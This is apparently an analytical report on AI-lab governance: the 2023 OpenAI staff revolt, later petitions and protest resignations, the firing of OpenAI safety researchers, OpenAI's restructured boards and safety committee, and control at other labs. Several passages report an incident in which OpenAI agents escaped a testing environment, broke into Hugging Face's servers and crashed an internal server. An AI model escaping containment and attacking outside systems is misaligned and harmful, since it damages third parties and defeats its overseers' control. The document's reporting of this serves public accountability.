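Conditions at OpenAI in November 2023 were close to the bottom right of the table. Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff. OpenAI's employees were also waiting for a tender offer, in which employees of a private company sell shares to investors at a set price. The sale valued OpenAI at a reported $86 billion, although Charan put the figure at "some $80 billion". If the investors withdrew, employees would lose their chance to sell their shares for cash. Whether Microsoft's offer was a good substitute depended on how much Microsoft would have compensated them for the lost shares, since a salary alone would have been worth much less.

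Greg Brockman and three senior researchers had resigned before Microsoft's offer. After it, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave. That jump fits the example, but the timing doesn't prove that the offer caused it. The board had also refused to bring Altman back and chosen another chief executive that same night, and either decision could have angered people enough to sign.

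Signing the letter did not commit anyone to leaving, so the directors could have treated it as a bluff. They never tested it, so no one knows how many people would have left. But with a tipping point of 40 per cent, 308 departures out of 770 would have made leaving the better choice for everyone else, so the threat would have been serious even if more than half of the signatories were bluffing. At 20 per cent, 154 departures would have been enough.

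Staff can gain power by threatening to destroy a company only if its directors want it to survive. According to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI director Helen Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened that position. If the staff had moved together, they could have continued much the same research at a company with no nonprofit board above it, so destroying OpenAI would not have stopped or slowed the work. The offer therefore made it easier for staff to leave and made their leaving worse for the mission the directors were supposed to protect.

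Social pressure probably increased the number of signatures. The first people to sign a letter threatening to leave take a risk, because the board might win and punish them. Once most of their colleagues have signed, the board can hardly punish everyone, and the risk shifts to those who have not signed, particularly if the chief executive may soon return. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of willingness to leave than the first hundred. How many people signed reluctantly is unknown.

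### Loyalty, money, fear and silence

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation for the letter, and many of the several hundred engineers who signed it may well have admired him. Loyalty is a less likely motive for the best-documented signatories, because Mira Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him and Sutskever had voted to remove him. But both were senior executives with unusual histories, so their motives are weak evidence of the engineers' motives. Employees could also have felt loyal to one another, and those who wanted to keep their team together had a reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman.

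Almost everyone at OpenAI had a financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they thought about it. Money does not fully explain what Sutskever did, since he held a large stake in OpenAI and still voted for a dismissal that put that stake at risk. For other employees, the effect of money is very hard to separate from fear that the company would collapse, because they would have lost their savings, colleagues and work together. Separating the two would require comparing staff who had a lot of equity to sell with staff who had little, and no such comparison is public.

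Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. She said she had been clear throughout that her task was to provide continuity and stability. This account of her motive flatters her, but it agrees with her sworn testimony and the messages she sent at the time. Her fear of collapse was also partly circular, since OpenAI was in danger chiefly because its people might leave, and each person who acted on that fear made it more reasonable for the others.

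The directors gave staff no example of what Altman had done, so employees who cared about OpenAI's mission had nothing to weigh against the visible risk to the company. This silence can explain why nobody organised a letter supporting the board, but it is less convincing as the reason staff wanted to leave. A full explanation might also have failed to persuade them, because so much of the evidence concerned quarrels among executives.

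Evidence from the time best supports the explanation that staff threatened to leave because they feared the company would collapse, and that Microsoft's offer made leaving practical. The share sale must have increased that fear, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Influence over policy and political spending

Most technology workers could not make such a threat. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes how they have generally lost bargaining power since the hiring boom of a few years ago, especially because of AI. Elite AI researchers are an exception because several labs want to hire them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

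In September 2026, researchers seem to have changed how Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent his own money. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on American elections). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the fund campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation or a halt to building data centres. After months of criticism, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

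Journalists who saw internal messages on Slack, the company's chat system, took a stronger view (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم, in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), attributed the retreat to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. If so, the risk of departures changed a decision although nobody had made a joint threat. But "distraction" is also a plausible reason to drop an unpopular donation, and the two reasons overlap, since staff who are angry enough to leave are distracting. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, reported a $25 million gift from the couple to the group, but it is uncertain which half of the pledge this was. Brockman's announcement is therefore firmer evidence of staff influence than the final sum is.

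Curi also describes effects on legislation. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers claim some of the credit, but people close to the companies told Curi that executives acted because they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026.

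One person close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint, if accurate, is some evidence that the researchers have real influence, because the person making it had no wish to flatter them.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of several labs signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The signatories argue that no company or country can easily slow down alone. The labs' problem resembles that of an employee who would leave only if colleagues left too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need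 to coordinate.

Both managers and staff signed this petition, and nobody threatened to leave in it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Because so many executives signed, later moves towards pacing are not necessarily victories for the staff. But the petition let researchers at competing labs see how many of them agreed, which would help them if they ever wanted to pressure their employers together.

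### Resigning in protest

A researcher who resigns alone puts pressure on a lab through what they say in public and how colleagues respond. One departure cannot threaten the lab with collapse, and the lab can usually replace the person's work. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. The resignation that drew the most attention came that September.

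Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own whether to develop such dangerous systems.

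Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes him more credible on whether warnings about extinction are marketing, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what pressure to race would do later. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how an insider judges the whole race than of any particular failure at Anthropic.

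Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that other current and former employees also spoke up in support. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He had planned to explain why later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do so that week, as he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

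Amodei's response suggests that a chief executive's public agreement with a critic may change little. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". According to paddo, Amodei then published a plan to keep building. By then Coxon's announcement had 169 million views. A chief executive who shares a critic's fears can welcome the criticism but still not change course if he thinks that stopping would only help competitors.

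Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing his reasons in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 2026). He argues that Anthropic's good intentions can lead it astray. People who believe their lab is more responsible than its competitors have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and so to relax safety commitments that might slow it down. They also have a reason to think badly of those competitors, since their own work is harder to justify if the others are trustworthy too. He believes Anthropic's hostility towards OpenAI and China has hampered cooperation.

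Zarkesh also credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks. He lists recent sacrifices it made on its own, including delaying its next large pretraining run, embedding outside evaluators in the company and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He does not attribute these to pressure from staff. He says few people leave Anthropic, and that he did not see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

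### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident, disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

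OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but it did not disclose what the information was. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

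The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she was given the access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model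 to the press.

The two accounts disagree more about whether the rules were broken than about what happened. OpenAI refers to "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, because a general rule on confidential information can be clear even when it is unclear how it applies to a new kind of outside audit. OpenAI has good reasons to protect secrets and may have reasons not to publish details about former employees. But without those details, outsiders and most staff cannot tell whether the breaches were serious enough for dismissal.

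Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also fear that OpenAI will use the episode to give outside auditors less access, and they urged it to keep its public promise to embed such auditors in the company. News of David Robinson's resignation came in the same week. Some headlines called him "safety head", which overstates his post, since he led the transparency team within OpenAI's safety systems group. *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a summary of other media by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, dated 3 October, placed the resignation "last week". He may therefore have resigned before the dismissals, so the order of the news is not evidence that he left in protest.

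Staff argued about the dismissals but, as far as is publicly known, did not threaten to leave en masse, even though 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition on pacing a few months earlier, by the three researchers' count. The example suggests why. No competitor had offered everyone jobs, the company's survival was not in doubt, and employees who objected could not tell how many others would leave. OpenAI's management gave about as little explanation as the board had in 2023, so an unexplained dismissal is not enough on its own to start a revolt. Whom a company dismisses also matters, since three researchers have a much smaller following than a chief executive.

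### Whether staff power is a safeguard

The case for staff power is that the ability to leave remains a check on executives when formal checks fail. Researchers see for themselves how the models behave, so they are harder to mislead than a board. Korbak and colleagues call them "a frontline defense against things going wrong". They are also scarce and wanted by competitors, so executives cannot easily replace them or ignore them as they might an outside critic. Nor can executives remove this power by changing the company's charter or choosing friendlier directors. On this view, Brockman's retreat is a modest example of the check working.

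The case against staff having this power is that employees who sign a letter do not owe the mission the duty that a nonprofit's directors do, and their shares may give them a strong interest in the outcome. In 2023 OpenAI's staff, who had not seen the evidence against the chief executive, forced out directors who were trying to hold him to account. Even if every signatory acted in good faith, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive failed when the directors used it. A future board with stronger grounds for dismissal will have to consider whether the staff would let it act.

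During the revolt, OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, sided with the staff by offering them jobs. The directors they opposed represented a charitable mission. Charan regards the revolt as a victory of talent over capital, in which employees claimed power over a board and won, but that description fits an ordinary company better than it fits OpenAI.

The example suggests that staff power works better for some demands than for others. In 2023 employees made a demand that would protect the value of their shares. A demand that the lab slow down or give up a profitable product could lower that value, so employees could lose money even if they won. Demands also differ in how much the lab must give up. Dropping a political donation requires almost no sacrifice, but Coxon wanted the labs to stop racing, which would require a large one. His chief executive was sympathetic, but the lab did not halt.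 Anthropic's delay of a training run was a significant sacrifice in the direction many researchers wanted, but its leaders had also publicly supported pacing, so the delay is weak evidence of what staff could win against their leaders' opposition.

Staff power also depends on where people can go. OpenAI staff could credibly threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them, and Microsoft had its own interest in OpenAI's technology. When researchers' leverage over their employer depends on a competitor's willingness to hire them, that competitor influences which threats are believable. It is more likely to welcome a team that wants to build models faster than one that wants everybody to slow down.

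Zarkesh's letter also raises doubt about whether staff will object at all. A lab that recruits people for their belief in its mission gets employees who care about safety, but they may share their leaders' blind spots. Hubinger's public reply to Coxon is evidence that employees of such a lab can still speak bluntly about its failings. But he stayed, and many colleagues who agree with Coxon may also conclude that the work is safer in their hands than in a competitor's. Executives have little to fear from critics who reason this way, even those who understand the danger well.

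## Who controls OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the newer labs

Staff can threaten to leave a lab, but only someone with formal control can dismiss its head. The labs differ greatly in who holds that control. They also differ in who can overrule a dismissal and what changes if the founder leaves. OpenAI's arrangement is the most complicated, because a charity controls the company and two state governments supervise the charity.

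### OpenAI's rebuilt board

In May 2024, two months after Sam Altman rejoined OpenAI's board, the directors formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise them on safety across the company. OpenAI (2024) named Altman among the four directors leading it, so the chief executive helped supervise his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed later that summer, and OpenAI said his appointment would add expertise in AI safety. In September the board set out the committee's present powers, Kolter became its chair, and Altman left it.

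The sworn evidence doesn't fully support the claim by Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman selected OpenAI's current board himself. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, is still a director, and Microsoft vetoed at least two candidates for the board formed after the dismissal. But as far as is publicly known, nobody joined the new board against Altman's wishes.

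### The conversion of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would keep a "significant" but non-controlling stake. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), traces the plan partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI abolishing the cap on investors' profits.

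OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, to accept the change. A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for straying from its purpose, so American states leave that job largely to their attorneys general. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would "remain in control". OpenAI described this as the board's own decision, made after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. Fried and Reiter write that the attorneys general insisted on it. Both accounts can be true, but the directors had announced the opposite plan five months earlier.

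OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 per cent. The conversion removed the profit caps, so the Foundation lost its claim to all profits above them and now shares in the Group's growth like other shareholders. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the combined value of the stake and the warrant at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

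### Who can dismiss Altman now

The Group's board can dismiss Altman as chief executive. If the board refuses, the Foundation can replace the directors with people who will. The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors regardless of the size of its stake, and OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace them at any time.

The other shareholders have much less power. Under the Group's charter, which Fried and Reiter examined, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, or three people on a nine-member board. If votes match the stakes held in October 2025, a removal would need about 49 of the 74 percentage points that the Foundation does not own. Microsoft has 27 and would need 22 more from investors and employees. Microsoft, investors and employees all pressed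 for Altman's return in 2023, and together they could now legally remove a few directors who opposed him. But the Foundation would choose the replacements, so Fried and Reiter conclude that the right has "little bite".

If the Group's board dismissed Altman, the Foundation could reverse the decision by appointing directors who would rehire him. In practice, mostly the same people would be reviewing their own decision. Before July 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The overlap lets the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing, which a separate board might not, but directors who have approved something at the Group are unlikely to object to it at the Foundation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors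 as largely deferring to Altman, though no public dispute has tested that.

If Altman left, OpenAI's formal arrangements would stay the same, because the Foundation holds the special rights. But the company could still lose many of the people who threatened to follow him in 2023.

### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the terms on which California agreed not to object. A San Francisco court would decide any dispute over them, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar terms.

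Most importantly, the Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. On everything else, they have the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors. The board can therefore consider profit when it decides what to charge for a subscription, but it may not consider lost sales when it decides whether to delay a model that could help hackers. The rule's effect depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security matters, and OpenAI has not published how it determines that.

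The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the Group but can attend all of its board meetings and receives the information given to its directors.

The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its sole right to appoint directors. It does not need the state's permission, but the attorney general could use the time to prepare a lawsuit. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N shares, so nonprofit control is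 secure against investors acting alone but much less secure if the directors no longer want it.

### The safety committee in practice

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But he did not say how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell how much they affected the company.

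OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the conversion, reviewed OpenAI's record against the attorneys general's terms. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber tests. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew any of this at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

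These decisions concerned testing models inside the company before release. The committee's power to stop a release cannot prevent harm during testing. Its right of approval might also cover testing, but the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain rates the Group as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The evidence supports only "potentially", because the incident shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed but not that its directors weighed profits when they should not have.

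The committee's main weakness is probably a lack of information. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A committee without its own staff is much like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, even if its veto is strong.

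Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has since joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee, the OpenAI Foundation announced. At the Group, he is only a non-voting observer. The attorneys general had required that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. The California memorandum refers to a "current" director, which may have meant someone already on the board, but Christiano's appointment serves the same purpose. He kept a post at a US government centre that evaluates AI models, but agreed to recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

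### Preparing for a share listing

In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the American bank BNY, joined both OpenAI boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's website features both men's companies as customers. The attorneys general required most of the Group's directors to be independent, but they let the Group's board decide whether a business tie compromises a director's independence.

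Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since the Class N shares could remain in place. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares will remain and that the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if investors dislike the structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. No such request is public.

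Listing a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) on a stock exchange would let smaller shareholders sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. Before a listing, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the company can sue, which at OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025 meant a stake of $10 billion. After a listing, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

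### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that structures like OpenAI's can harm both investors and the mission. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors, do not answer to investors, and can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission. They think guardians may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all push for growth.

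Fried and Reiter's main precedent is Unilever's purchase of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board led by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the directors hurt Unilever and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

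Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman's dismissal, which was at least partly about safety, nearly destroyed investors' stakes. It ended with Altman back in charge and safety-minded researchers leaving to found competitors. They argue that the 2025 structure leaves this risk in place, since the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and may still put the mission before profit. Successful companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk also have a charitable owner, but Fried and Reiter find little reassurance in these examples. Those owners need profits to pay for a school or for medical research, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders, whereas OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop something profitable because it is dangerous.

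Anthropic's arrangement, by contrast, included what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which let a large enough majority of shareholders end its trust's power. They think this deters guardians from going too far but accept that it also weakens the guardians' ability to protect the public. They expect any future company that installs guardians to copy it.

Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger on the danger to investors than on the damage to the mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted one clear result and got the reverse. At OpenAI, nobody knows how safe the company would have been if the directors had kept Altman and never challenged him. Fried and Reiter write only that it "may well have been" left less safe. They count Mira Murati among the safety-minded researchers who left, but she testified that her complaints about Altman were entirely about management. WilmerHale also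 found that the 2023 directors prepared badly, and a better-prepared board with the same powers might have done better. With only two failures to study, it is hard to tell whether the structure or the directors' decisions were to blame. The paper discloses that Fried worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Not For Private Gain in effect argues the opposite, that OpenAI's guardians are too passive. Fried and Reiter partly agree about the near future. They doubt that the present directors will repeat the events of 2023, because the board has changed and competitors have caught up. They also expect the directors to fear that engineers would take an abandoned project to another company. Over decades, though, new directors will face disputes that nobody now foresees, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

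### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's chief executive can replace Google DeepMind's head, and Alphabet's board can overrule the chief executive. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes between them through shares with ten votes each, so together they could replace the board.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's senior managers had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing to their request. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because it depended on Google for money and computers and Google already owned its work. Founders who want to bind a future owner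 to a mission have much more bargaining power before they sell.

When Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, no voting rights were transferred. The lab can lose knowledge and staff when a founder leaves, but Alphabet keeps the right to choose the next leader.

### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he holds about 60 per cent of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can dismiss the head of Meta's AI lab. Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can vote them out. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but he has enough votes to defeat these proposals.

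Zuckerberg could stop leading Meta and keep control, because his super-voting shares would still let him choose the directors who supervised his successor. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, proposed a new class of shares, along with a rule that would have ended his voting majority if he stopped leading it. Shareholders sued over the new shares, and Facebook dropped the plan, including the rule, in 2017.

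Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, his rocket company, which bought the lab in February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes. Its board could formally object to how he runs xAI, but he has the votes to replace its members. Musk founded xAI in 2023. CNBC reported in 2025 that the lab had started as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to the public as well as shareholders, and had dropped that status by May 2024. If Musk left, xAI would lose its founder and SpaceX would lose its chief executive.

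### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Gioino notes that neither Mira Murati nor Ilya Sutskever adopted guardians at the labs they founded after leaving OpenAI.

Murati appears to have given herself protection that Altman lacked. According to press reports in 2025, her vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If so, the board could not dismiss her unless she voted for it, which rules out a surprise dismissal like Altman's. The lab has not published these terms, so it is unclear whether a successor would inherit her extra voting power. That power did not stop several senior colleagues from leaving in January 2026.

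Even less is public about Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 and has run since 2025. Its investors may have undisclosed rights over his position, but they would have little reason to remove him because the lab's appeal to them rests so heavily on his reputation. For the same reason, few labs face a greater risk from losing one person.

The choices of these two founders are weak evidence of whether guardians protect the public. Most founders would rather not give a board the power to dismiss them, and these two had recently seen that power used.

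### Concentrated control and staff revolts

| Lab | Who can dismiss its head | Who can overrule that | If the founder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Group's board | The Foundation's board, largely the same people | The Foundation keeps its powers |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board, and ultimately Page and Brin | Alphabet's control is unchanged |
| Meta | The board, in law | Zuckerberg, by replacing directors | He can keep his votes |
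| xAI | Musk, as head of its parent | SpaceX's board, which Musk can replace | The parent loses its leader too |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Reportedly nobody without Murati's vote | Reportedly Murati | Not public |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In the OpenAI revolt of 2023, staff backed the chief executive against the board. A revolt against a leader such as Zuckerberg or Musk would be much harder to win, because he would have to agree to go and staff would have no separate board to pressure. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also have large businesses besides AI, so they could survive a mass departure that would ruin a smaller lab. Staff could still get concessions on policy, since a leader may prefer changing a decision to losing a team.

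Concentrated control can help safety if the leader is careful. Zuckerberg could cancel a dangerous project at a loss, and no shareholder could remove him for it. A chief executive who fears dismissal may find that decision harder. But if a leader with this much power becomes reckless or dishonest, nobody inside the company can remove them. The remaining checks are governments, courts, lenders and the staff's ability to leave, and most of these work slowly or only after some damage.

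OpenAI's directors have the right to remove its chief executive for the sake of the mission. The one attempt to do so failed because the staff would not accept it, and the directors' legal powers are not much greater now. The safety committee's veto may be more effective. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's job and shares at once, while a two-month delay to a model gives few people a reason to resign. The committee also does not have to find a new leader whom the staff will follow. Engineers might still leave if the committee permanently blocked a major project. The veto is therefore most useful for delaying a model or getting it fixed, provided the committee learns of the danger in time.

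## Anthropic's trust, founder share and employee share

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of the company it controls. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the board, the seven co-founders hold a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, and employees vote on a few matters. The founders lose their majority if too many of them leave, and an employee who joins a rival loses their vote.

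Anthropic described this structure in its filing of 26 October 2026 and completed the share sale on 20 November. Zinner (2026) reviewed the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* and found the same division of power between the founders and the trust, and some details of how it works.

### Five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
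| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
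| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

Members of the public can buy only Class A shares, which carry a normal claim on profits but almost no power, because the founders' single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes. This majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

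The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, or roughly 1.7 billion between them. Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for charitable giving, which implies that the founders' combined stake was about 10 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the Class F share. The remaining 4.8 million shares would be worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83.

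Anthropic added founder control recently. While the company was preparing it, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes and wanted protection from outside shareholders. Similar arrangements are common. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter.

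Anthropic's Class N shares keep its suppliers out of shareholder votes. (OpenAI also has Class N shares, but the OpenAI Foundation uses those to appoint OpenAI's directors.) Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4 per cent. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public sale. If one of these partners sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares.

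Suppliers can influence a company without holding votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on its chips. Zinner points out that these contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

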